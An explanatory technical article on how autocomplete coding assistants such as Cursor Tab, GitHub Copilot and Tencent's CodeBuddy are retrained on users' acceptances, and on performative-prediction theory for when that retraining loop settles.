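# Performative stability of autocomplete models retrained on the acceptances they induce

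## What happens when an autocomplete model learns from its own users?

Autocomplete systems predict what a person is about to write and offer it at the cursor as a suggestion, or completion. Phone keyboards, email programs and code editors all have them. In a code editor, the suggestion usually appears as grey "ghost text" ahead of the cursor, and the user presses Tab to insert it or keeps typing to dismiss it. Operators keep an acceptance log, which records the suggestions shown, their context, and what users did with them. Some operators train later versions of the model on this log.

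The log's contents depend on which model was running at the time. People accept wordings because the model offered them, and the log doesn't record what they would otherwise have typed. A model trained on the log therefore learns partly from behaviour that the previous model caused, and once deployed it influences the training data for the next one. This cycle of deployment, data collection and retraining is called the retraining loop. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that dates from 2020, studies models that change their own future training data. It gives conditions under which the loop settles on a stable model, and terms for assessing whether that model is any good.

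### From keystroke to training example

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how GitHub Copilot, a widely used code assistant, handled suggestions in August 2022. When the programmer paused, Copilot turned part of the surrounding code into a prompt and sent it to a language model, which returned a suggestion after a short delay. The programmer accepted the suggestion with a keystroke or rejected it by continuing to type. For every suggestion shown, Copilot stored the time, the programmer's action, the prompt and the suggestion.

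The current version sends more context. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report by teams at Microsoft, describes a prompt that contains recently viewed snippets, the current file, a history of recent edits and the line at the cursor. Accepted text becomes part of the file, so one suggestion can influence the next before anyone retrains the model. The model returns one or more edits, or an empty string to indicate no suggestion. Some systems add a separate filter that withholds a suggestion when its predicted chance of acceptance falls below a threshold.

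Training on users' responses requires a rule for turning them into labels. Microsoft's report counts suggestions as accepted, dismissed or ignored. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the documentation of RLinf, a reinforcement-learning project, describes a cruder rule. Pressing Tab counts as an acceptance, while making any other edit or going ten seconds without pressing Tab counts as a rejection, even if the user has stepped away.

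Nor does acceptance settle what happens to the text. People accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it, or delete it. For this reason the engineers behind GitHub's *The road to better completions* track "accepted and retained" characters alongside the acceptance rate. The logs that Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, obtained from a large technology company show how much a single entry can hold. Each of their 66,329 entries includes:

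- the code before the cursor and the suggestion itself;
- whether the developer accepted it, and what share of its length;
- any changes the developer made to it before the next suggestion;
- the code the developer wrote unaided in between;
- timings and the editor version.

The entry may then become training data. Since 24 April 2026, for example, GitHub's policy has allowed training on outputs that individual Copilot users accepted or modified, along with the code around the cursor, unless those users opt out.

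A new model can also learn from an old one without any user involvement. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) explains that, for Copilot's latest inline model, engineers had the old completion model generate ghost text, filtered it for quality with another language model, and trained the new model on the result. This technique, called distillation, can pass on the old model's habits even if no user ever accepts a suggestion that reflects them.

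### Imitation, filtering and reward

One log can serve quite different training objectives, and the loop behaves differently under each.

The simplest objective is imitation, in which the model learns to predict the text the user ended up with from the context. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that text. Cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 60 per cent of users in some context write one phrase, the best-fitting model gives that phrase a probability of 0.6.

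Much depends on which text the model imitates. GitHub's engineers first trained a model for "next edit suggestions", which propose changes near the cursor as well as continuations, on pull requests, the packages of finished changes that developers submit for review. That model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than a language model with no special training. Pull requests omit the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts and nearly all the moments when the right move was to change nothing. Training on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked much better. Even so, Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026) found in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* that a model trained on replayed cursor movements proposed jumps too often, because the recordings yielded far fewer examples of staying put than of moving. Training by imitation shows the model what good edits look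 like but provides no direct way to mark an edit as bad.

A second objective is to predict acceptance. A classifier trained on the log estimates the chance that the user will accept a given suggestion, and then serves as the display filter. The model that writes the suggestions does not change. Mozannar and colleagues built such a filter from the reactions of 535 programmers to about 168,000 suggestions. Replaying the log, they estimated that the filter could hide a quarter of the suggestions shown, and that programmers would have rejected 95 per cent of the hidden ones.

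Mozannar and colleagues also derive where to set the display threshold if the aim is to save time. Showing a suggestion takes up the time spent reading it and any time spent waiting for it. Accepting it saves the time needed to write the code by hand, minus the time needed to fix the suggestion. The threshold is the reading and waiting time divided by the time an acceptance saves. If reading and waiting take 3 seconds and an acceptance saves 12, the threshold is a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. In practice, they could not accurately estimate reading, writing or editing times, so their filter uses only the predicted chance of acceptance.

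The remaining objective makes acceptance itself the goal. In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that earned more. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company behind the code editor Cursor does this. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence nothing. With acceptance probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

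$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so showing it pays exactly when *p* exceeds 25 per cent. The display threshold thus ends up inside the model, with no need for a separate filter. The method they use, policy gradient, requires data generated by the very model under training. Each update therefore has to go out to users before the next can begin, and the training cannot run without the loop.

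Reinforcement learning can work without users' acceptances. For Copilot's edit models, the reward comes from a large language model that grades each suggestion against written criteria. GitHub's engineers use acceptances later, when they compare candidate models on live traffic to decide which one to ship.

The objectives diverge even in a simple case. Suppose that two wordings, A ("for example") and B ("for instance"), are interchangeable, and that 60 per cent of finished texts contain A and 40 per cent contain B. Suppose also that users accept A 60 per cent of the time when they see it, and B 40 per cent. A model trained by imitation gives A a probability of 0.6. A filter with a threshold of 25 per cent shows both wordings, while one with a threshold of 50 per cent hides B. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the average reward is 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B, so the model that maximizes reward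 always offers A.

### What people write and how readily they accept

A deployed model can alter its future training data by changing what people write. A user who was about to type "for example" might accept "for instance" instead. Even a user who doesn't accept a suggestion might use its wording in the next sentence.

A suggestion can also change how readily people accept later ones. Duvvur and colleagues designed their system on the premise that an unnecessary suggestion interrupts users and makes them less likely to trust the next one, but this was a product team's judgement, not an experimental result. Jiang and colleagues found that accepted suggestions went disproportionately to developers and projects with a record of frequent acceptance. Accepting suggestions may make developers more likely to accept later ones, or some developers may just be easier to please. This kind of log is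 not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The distinction matters because the two effects change training differently. A shift in what people write directly changes the data used for imitation. A shift in how readily they accept suggestions changes the acceptance classifier's labels and the rewards in reinforcement learning, but it affects imitation only by adding more model-written text to the data. A model could therefore raise its acceptance rate just because users trust it more, without making better suggestions.

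### The theory of predictions that people react to

People worried that predictions could undermine themselves long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a public forecast can be correct even after people react to it, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. In Simon's argument, the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both between 0 and 1. An unbroken curve from the left edge of this square to the right must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.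 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the question into the standard theory of machine learning, which had assumed that models cannot affect the source of their data. Their paper, also called *Performative Prediction*, first circulated in 2020 and gave the later survey its title. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes statements such as "I promise" that perform the act they name.

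The central device is the distribution map. It assigns to each model, identified by its parameters θ, the distribution of data that appears when that model is deployed:

$$z = (x, y) \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta).$$

For autocomplete, *x* is the context at the cursor and *y* is what the user goes on to write, or whether they accept the suggestion. Both can depend on θ, since accepted suggestions become part of later contexts. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model, not on the models deployed before it. This assumption will be less accurate when users have habits formed with earlier models.

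Repeated risk minimization is the theory's idealized version of retraining. Each new model minimizes *R*<sub>t</sub>, the average of the loss ℓ (its penalty for poor predictions) on the data that the previous model induced:

$$R_t(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]\ \text{ with }\ z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta} R_t(\theta).$$

The θ<sub>t</sub> inside D belongs to the old model, whose suggestions users saw. The minimization chooses the new model while holding the old data fixed, although the new model will change the data again once deployed. This is imitation when the loss is cross-entropy, and it trains the filter when the data are accept-or-reject labels. Cursor's method fits this description less closely because each deployment supplies a small update instead of a complete refit. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a related scheme that takes a single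 gradient step per round.

A performatively stable model is one that is already the best fit to the data it induces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

Retraining a performatively stable model on the data it induces returns it unchanged. An operator can test for stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new model to that data, and checking whether the new one does any better on it. The test requires no other knowledge of the distribution map. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe. Another model might still achieve a lower loss on the data that it would induce itself. The model with the lowest such loss is the performative optimum, which is in general different from the stable model.

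### Two wordings and three numbers

The wordings A and B are the smallest example in which all of this can happen. They are interchangeable, so neither is more correct than the other.

The example works in log-odds. If the probability of A is *p*, its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

with the natural logarithm. An even split gives 0, a 60 per cent chance gives about 0.41, a 40 per cent chance about −0.41. Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so adding a push to them never produces an impossible probability.

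Let *s* be users' own leaning, the log-odds that they would write A rather than B with no suggestions at all. Let *h* be the log-odds that the deployed model gives to A over B. And let *b*, the feedback strength, say how far users' log-odds move for each unit of *h*. With the model deployed, users write A with log-odds

$$s + b\,h.$$

This is the distribution map of the example. Imitation fits the next model to exactly those log-odds, so one round of retraining takes the model from *h*<sub>t</sub> to

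$$h_{t+1} = s + b\,h_t.$$

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining on outcomes that are the sum of a stable signal, independent of the model, and feedback proportional to the deployed prediction. In one example, a video platform, the signal is a video's quality, and the feedback comes from giving more prominence to videos the platform predicts people will watch. The analysis extends to logistic responses, the kind considered here, and allows both signal and feedback to vary by context.

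Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer A, so *s* is 0.41, and let *b* be 0.5. The first model learned from text written before any suggestions existed, so its *h* is also 0.41. Once the model is live, users' log-odds rise to about 0.61 and roughly 65 per cent of them write A, which is the share the second model learns.

The number *b* combines how often the suggestion appears, how many people read it, and how many of those accept it. If *b* is zero, users ignore the model. If it is negative, they avoid whatever the model suggests, much as drivers avoid a route that an app has recommended to everyone. If users become more willing to accept suggestions, *b* rises, but the basic example holds it fixed. The example also assumes that people respond in proportion to the model's log-odds. If the editor showed only the likelier wording, the response would be closer to a sudden jump at the point where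 the two wordings are equally likely.

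## Which products retrain on accepted suggestions, and how often?

The example with two wordings treats each round of retraining as one step and doesn't specify how long it takes. In real products, a round can take two hours or half a year. Some operators reward the model directly for acceptances, while others use acceptances mainly to choose between models trained on something else.

### Acceptance as the reward

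Cursor Tab, the suggestion system in the Cursor editor, comes closest to retraining continuously. Its model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues report that rolling out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At that pace, an uninterrupted run would make 12 to 16 updates a day. If all traffic went to the newest checkpoint, each update could draw on 25 to 33 million requests. The usable number is smaller because some requests lead to no suggestion. Cursor has also not disclosed what share of its users a checkpoint reaches.

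Under Cursor's simplified reward of 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for silence, showing a suggestion pays only above a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. An operator can set any other threshold τ by paying 1 − τ for an acceptance and charging τ for a rejection. With acceptance probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

$$p\,(1-\tau) - (1-p)\,\tau = p - \tau.$$

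Multiplying both rewards by ten would leave the threshold where it is, because only their ratio matters.

The 25 per cent threshold is an illustration, however. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Cursor has not published the full formula, so the real threshold is unknown and may differ between long and short suggestions.

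The model produced by this training makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28 per cent higher. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions per opportunity as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but reject fewer, so the overall gain is fewer interruptions. Cursor doesn't give the old acceptance rate, but if it was 30 per cent, users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. In the same situations the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30, though not necessarily the same 30, and reject about 49.

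A higher acceptance rate can also come with less useful output. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes A/B tests of a display filter in JetBrains' code editors. The filter raised the acceptance rate but lowered the share of code that users produced through completion.

Such filters can also respond to users without retraining. Jackson and colleagues cite Parth Thakkar, who examined Copilot's software in 2022 and found a filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid those scoring below 15 per cent. One feature was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so a rejection could affect what the user saw next.

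Cursor has not disclosed how many updates separated its old model from the new one, or how the acceptance rate changed from one update to the next. Its figures show that retraining improved on the old model, but they are not enough to tell whether the model was converging.

An outside reproduction doesn't help with that question either. In October 2025, RLinf's engineers rebuilt Cursor's method, but they lacked enough real users, so they had a language model score the completions. Their small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. The training examples came from a fixed public dataset that no earlier version of the model had influenced, so the experiment tested the learning algorithm but not how a model's suggestions affect its later training data.

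### Acceptance as a test

GitHub's engineers do most of Copilot's training before users respond to its suggestions. They trained the completion model they described in 2025 first on nearly 10 million code repositories, then on synthetic examples that taught it to fill a gap without overwriting the code on either side. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward code that was valid, relevant to the file and likely to save the programmer work. GitHub had originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but its engineers concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They now also track how many suggested characters programmers keep, how often suggestions appear and how quickly they arrive. In production, the new model had a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate, and programmers accepted and kept 20 per cent more characters.

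GitHub's next-edit model has a similar history. The team releases few of the dozens of candidates it trains each month. It runs them on test cases, has colleagues try them, and exposes the most promising to a small share of real traffic. After the launch in February 2025, the team shipped major updates in April, May and November, and it rejected nearly thirty candidates in a row over the summer. The changes below are relative to the model in production before each release. The last column is the product of the two before it, as with Cursor's figures.

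| Release in 2025 | Rate of showing suggestions | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions per opportunity (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

GitHub's May and November releases look much like Cursor's new model, with fewer suggestions, a higher acceptance rate and about as many acceptances, but GitHub did not use acceptance as the reward. The May update followed complaints about too many suggestions, and the engineers reduced the number partly by adding examples in which the right response was no edit. A rising acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a company trains on acceptances.

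In September 2026 Visual Studio Code's engineers announced that a single model had replaced Copilot's separate models for completions, nearby edits and distant edits. A language model still grades the new model's suggestions during training, but users' reactions influence training indirectly, through the grader. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* explains that the team compared the grader's results with recorded acceptances and dismissals, had an AI agent rewrite the grader's instructions where the two disagreed, and repeated this for 24 rounds. This reduced incorrect failing grades by 8.4 per cent and incorrect passing grades by 1.1 per cent. The grader's standards thus partly reflect how users received an earlier model's suggestions. But the team describes one calibration on a fixed set of cases, which links users' reactions to training much more weakly than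 Cursor's process does.

Three earlier models also supplied about 84,000 of the 180,000 training examples used in the last stage. To teach the model to propose several edits at once, the engineers had their best checkpoint predict what should follow a known edit and used its valid predictions as additional labels.

Before release, the team counts, besides acceptances, the suggestions that users dismiss or ignore and the accepted characters that remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. It also measures recurring engagement, the proportion of users who accept suggestions on at least two different days. A candidate must achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in any of the measures chosen as safeguards.

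These tests showed that the log depends on the editor as well as the model. When the engineers kept the model fixed and stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, dismissals per user fell by 22 per cent. When they turned off a feature that reveals long suggestions bit by bit, acceptances fell by 10 per cent. In the notation of performative prediction, θ should therefore include the rules for displaying suggestions as well as the model's weights, because changing either changes D(θ).

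In the final comparison, the new model with the old editor settings reduced the characters retained at 30 seconds by 13 per cent and increased dismissals by 12 per cent. With the new settings, dismissals were 10 per cent lower than under the previous system, and neither acceptances nor retained characters differed significantly. The drop in dismissals therefore cannot be attributed to the model alone.

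### Permission to train on Copilot data

GitHub disclosed in March 2026 that during the previous year it had started training models on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and that acceptance rates had risen in several programming languages. It did not give figures for the rise or name the models.

The policy in force since 24 April 2026 extends the programme to Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts. It excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise accounts and all enterprise-owned repositories. The data can include accepted or modified outputs, the code around them, prompts, file names, comments and ratings of suggestions.

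Under *GitHub's Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), a user can opt out in the privacy settings, after which GitHub stops collecting the data. Anyone who had already turned off an earlier setting for product improvement stays opted out. GitHub may share the data with affiliates, including Microsoft, for their own AI development, but they must also honor the user's opt-out. Outside model providers do not receive the data for their own training.

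GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may use the prompts and code snippets that Copilot handles while someone works in one.

This policy makes a feedback loop possible, but neither announcement names a released model trained on data from the newly available accounts or gives a retraining schedule. Although GitHub had already used some interaction data from Microsoft employees in training, it has not disclosed whether each new model is trained on users' reactions to the previous model's suggestions.

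### Learning from the code that users keep

Tencent's CodeBuddy, another coding assistant, trains on the code that remains after the user has finished with a suggestion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system collects this code. When the editor requests a completion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. The user then fills the gap by typing or accepting suggestions. Once the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats the code in the gap as the completion the model should have given.

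That answer is often too long, because the user may have written several more lines before leaving. A larger language model therefore cuts it down to a unit that a person could check in seconds. Further checks remove invalid code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the autocomplete model should have suggested anything. The autocomplete model then learns to imitate the remaining text.

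Because the gap can contain accepted suggestions, the model may learn from its own earlier output. If an operator repeated this process with fresh data after every deployment, the result would resemble the two-wordings example. One of Echo's filters could strengthen the feedback. To exclude oddities such as large pasted blocks, it gives less weight to user edits that are improbable under a language model. If that language model resembles the deployed one, the filter will also give less weight to some of the edits that differ most from the deployed model's usual output.

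Dong and colleagues worked with a service that had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests a day. Over five months, acceptance rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent, but the share of users' code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent. Among external users, acceptance went from 25.0 per cent with the earlier model to 37.6 per cent with Echo, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the conventions of one company's programmers.

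Dong and colleagues attribute the five-month rise to successive improvements in how they extracted, shortened, checked and mixed the data, so it is not evidence of five months of closed-loop retraining. They used a fixed set of 50,000 samples for the main training so that they could compare experiments fairly. In a separate test on Python code, larger datasets of up to 200,000 samples gave better offline results, but adding more data from one period is different from adding new data that each successive model has influenced. They present Echo as a system for continuous learning but don't give the interval between a deployment and the next round of training.

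### How the cycles compare

Cursor has also applied its approach to Composer, an agent that carries out programming tasks on instruction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours, more than twice as long as Tab's. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before deployment.

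Feedback on Composer also takes longer to arrive. Users accept or ignore a Tab suggestion within seconds, whereas they typically respond to a Composer edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result.

The length of a retraining cycle does not by itself show how much the model changes. Cursor updates an existing model once per cycle, while a new Copilot release can follow months of work and a change of architecture.

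| System | Signal from users | Kind of retraining | Cycle length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Acceptance or rejection; full reward formula undisclosed | Reinforcement learning on the current model's suggestions | 1.5–2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to the agent's work; full reward formula undisclosed | Reinforcement learning on the current or a very recent model's output | About 5 hours |
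| Copilot completion model, 2025 | Acceptance, retained characters and other measures in A/B tests | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on quality, relevance and helpfulness | Undisclosed |
| Copilot next-edit model, 2025 | Volunteers' editing sessions for training; acceptance and hiding in A/B tests | Imitation, later followed by reinforcement learning with a language-model grader | No fixed cycle disclosed; updates in April, May and November |
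| Copilot unified model, 2026 | Acceptances and dismissals to calibrate the grader; wider measures in A/B tests | Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a language-model grader | No fixed cycle disclosed |
| Copilot interaction-data programme | Prompts, context, ratings, and accepted or modified outputs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Echo in Tencent's CodeBuddy | Code left in place after the user's edits | Imitation; main training on a fixed set of 50,000 samples | Undisclosed |

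## When does repeated retraining settle?

The companies' disclosures don't show when repeated retraining settles, so most of the answer has to come from theory. The example with two wordings is simple enough to solve exactly.

### Solving the two-wordings example

Suppose that 55 per cent of users would choose wording A unaided, so their own leaning *s* is about 0.2, and that the feedback strength *b* is 0.5. The first model has no preference, so its log-odds *h* are 0. Each retraining replaces *h* with *s* + *bh*, so the log-odds go from 0 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on. They approach 0.4, where 60 per cent of users write A.

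The limit is the value that retraining leaves unchanged. Setting *h* equal to *s* + *bh* gives

$$h^* = \frac{s}{1-b}, \qquad h_{t+1}-h^* = b\,(h_t-h^*).$$

By the second equation, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by *b*, whatever the starting point. Hardt proves the same for models whose log-odds vary with the context. If *b* is negative, the model overshoots before settling. For example, when *b* is −0.5, the sequence runs 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.15 and settles near 0.13.

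The loop converges for any *b* between −1 and 1, but the outcome varies a great deal, even with the same users:

| Feedback strength *b* | Stable log-odds | Users who write A | Rounds to cover 95% of the distance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2 | 55% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 88% | 29 |

With *b* at 0.9, a slight preference for A becomes a large majority, and the model that produces it is stable. Retraining can therefore converge even when the suggestions have greatly distorted users' choices.

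Strong feedback also slows convergence. An operator that retrained three times a year would need almost ten years for 29 rounds. In practice, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people stop retraining once the updates fall below some threshold, which can mislead them about how close the model is to settling. If the last update moved the log-odds by 0.02, the model is still 0.02 from its stable point when *b* is 0.5, but 0.18 away when *b* is 0.9.

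Hardt offers a way to calculate the stable point after two rounds, without waiting for retraining to settle. Dividing an update by the one before it gives *b*. In the first example, the model moved by 0.2 and then by 0.1, so *b* is 0.5. The operator can then work out *s* and calculate the stable point. This only works if users' leanings and responsiveness stay the same in the meantime.

### The convergence theorem

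Real models have many parameters, and users' responses rarely follow such a neat formula. The theorem that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 covers a much wider class of loops. It rests on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how far the data can move when the deployed model changes. The theorem measures the gap between two distributions by the earth mover's distance, *W*<sub>1</sub>. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work (amount moved times distance) that turns one pile into the other. The map D is ε-sensitive if *W*<sub>1</sub>(D(θ), D(θ′)) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
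- **Joint smoothness, β**, limits how abruptly the loss can change slope. The gradient, which gives the slope in every parameter direction, changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, sets a minimum curvature. The loss is bowl-shaped in the parameters, and its gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

Let *G*(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data induced by θ. Under these assumptions,

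$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

One round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it geometrically from any starting model. With a ratio of 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model.

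The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′. By sensitivity, their data differ by at most ε times the distance between them. *G*(θ′) is the best fit to the second dataset, so the average gradient there is zero on that dataset. On the first dataset, by smoothness, the average gradient at *G*(θ′) is at most β times the difference in the data. By strong convexity, the distance from *G*(θ′) to *G*(θ), the best fit to the first dataset, is at most the size of that gradient divided by γ. The distance between the retrained models is therefore at most εβ/γ times the distance between θ and θ′. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has a single fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it.

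A loop can converge even when the theorem does not guarantee it. In the two-wordings example, the probability of A changes by at most 1/4 per unit of log-odds, so ε is at most *b*/4. For cross-entropy, β is 1 and γ is the smallest value of *p*(1 − *p*) among the models considered. With *b* at 0.5 and log-odds between 0 and 0.4, the ratio εβ/γ is about 0.52, close to the true factor of 0.5. With *b* at 0.9, the log-odds rise to 2, where the loss is much flatter, and the ratio is about 2.1. Because this is above 1, the theorem does not guarantee convergence, although the loop does converge.

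However, no one can tighten the bound for all loops. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem in which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. In all of them, the deployed model is a single number θ, and the data consist of one number *y* that depends on θ.

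The first example drops strong convexity. The loss is β*y*θ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the deployed model shifts the data so that *y* = εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is *y*, and retraining picks the lowest θ available, −1. That makes *y* negative, so the next round picks 1. Retraining alternates between the two extremes forever, however small ε is. A stable model exists at 0, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there. When the data are fixed, training doesn't need strong convexity, because a merely convex loss still leads to a best model, though more slowly.

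The second counterexample keeps the curvature but gives the loss a sharp corner whose position depends on the data. The penalty for being on the wrong side is so large that the best model is always exactly at the corner. As θ moves, the corner jumps from one side of zero to the other, and retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). Again, reducing ε doesn't make retraining settle.

In the third case, the loss is the squared error and the data follow *y* = 1 + εθ, which is the two-wordings recursion with *s* = 1 and *b* = ε. For this loss β equals γ, so the theorem requires ε < 1. When ε = 1, θ grows by 1 every round and no stable point exists. When ε > 1, θ diverges. There may also be no stable model if the response jumps instead of changing gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the loop alternates between 0 and 1.

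### Neural networks

Autocomplete models are neural networks, and their loss is not convex in the parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions, so no single set of parameters can be better than all the others.

The loss is usually convex in the predictions, though, and these are what users respond to. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore restate the theorem in terms of predictions. In their version, each round multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

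$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}.$$

Here γ is the curvature of the loss in the predictions, *M* is the loss's steepest slope, and *C* limits how much deployment can change the frequency of each input. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed *C* by measuring the distance between predictions on the data that a deployed model induces.

This result requires a stricter definition of sensitivity. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data by the χ² divergence, which squares each change in probability and divides it by the probability before the change. They show that the earth mover's distance isn't enough here by giving an example of a loop that alternates between two models at any sensitivity.

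Autocomplete fits this definition badly because it can make rare texts common. Suppose one user in a thousand would type a certain long completion unaided, but one in five writes it once the model offers it. That change adds 0.199² / 0.001, or about 40, to the divergence. If nobody would have typed it unaided, the divergence is infinite. Cross-entropy is also a problem because the slope of −log *p* gets steeper without limit as *p* approaches zero. Even if the model gives every text a probability of at least 0.001, *M* can be as large as 1,000.

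The formula also assumes that any blend of two models' predictions matches the predictions of some model in the class. Real networks don't satisfy this exactly. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error and networks that can closely approximate any required prediction. If twice the ratio is below 1, retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the approximation improves.

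One test of the theorem used a network with six hidden units for credit scoring, in a simulation where applicants who were refused a loan changed some of their details. Retraining converged in the settings where the theory guaranteed it. This supports the theorem, but the applicants' response was designed to satisfy its assumptions, and the network was tiny, so the result is weak evidence about a language model with billions of parameters.

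### Training on acceptances

With reinforcement learning, strong convexity fails even when the objective is written in terms of predictions. If the model offers wording *a* with probability π(*a*), and the average reward for that wording is *r*(*a*), the expected reward is the sum of π(*a*)*r*(*a*). This sum is linear in the probabilities, like the loss in the first counterexample. The best policy (the rule by which the model chooses what to offer) always offers the wording with the highest reward, however small the difference. Suppose A and B are equally popular, but users tire slightly of whichever one they keep seeing. After a round of A, the reward for B is slightly higher, so the next model offers only B, and full optimization alternates between them forever.

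The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of methods for training language models on people's judgements, describes it as common practice, with the supervised model from before reinforcement learning typically serving as the reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, times a weight λ. The optimal policy then has a simple form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as tilting the reference towards responses with high reward:

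$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\lambda}, \qquad h = h_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\lambda}.$$

The second equation applies the first to two wordings, A and B. Under Cursor's simplified reward, A's reward was 0.35 and B's was 0.15. If the reference model gives A a probability of 60 per cent, the optimal policy offers A 65 per cent of the time when λ is 1, 80 per cent when λ is 0.2, and always when there is no penalty.

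With the penalty, the earlier recursion also applies again. If A's lead in reward grows by *c* for each unit of the deployed model's log-odds, then *c*/λ replaces *b*, and the loop settles whenever λ is larger than the absolute value of *c*. A heavier penalty therefore makes the loop more stable by keeping the model closer to the reference. Some algorithms also limit how far each update can move from the previous model, but if A keeps its lead, this only slows the model's drift towards always offering A.

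*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) proves a more general result for settings where a policy changes both the rewards and what happens next. It uses a quadratic penalty instead of the KL divergence, and repeated optimization converges if the penalty's weight is large enough. In the paper's simulation, agents shared control of a figure moving through a grid. One agent retrained repeatedly while the others adapted to it, and the process settled only when the penalty was heavy enough. The weight needed for the proof grows at least as fast as the number of possible situations to the power of 1.5. This would be far too large to use for autocomplete, where every context is a situation.

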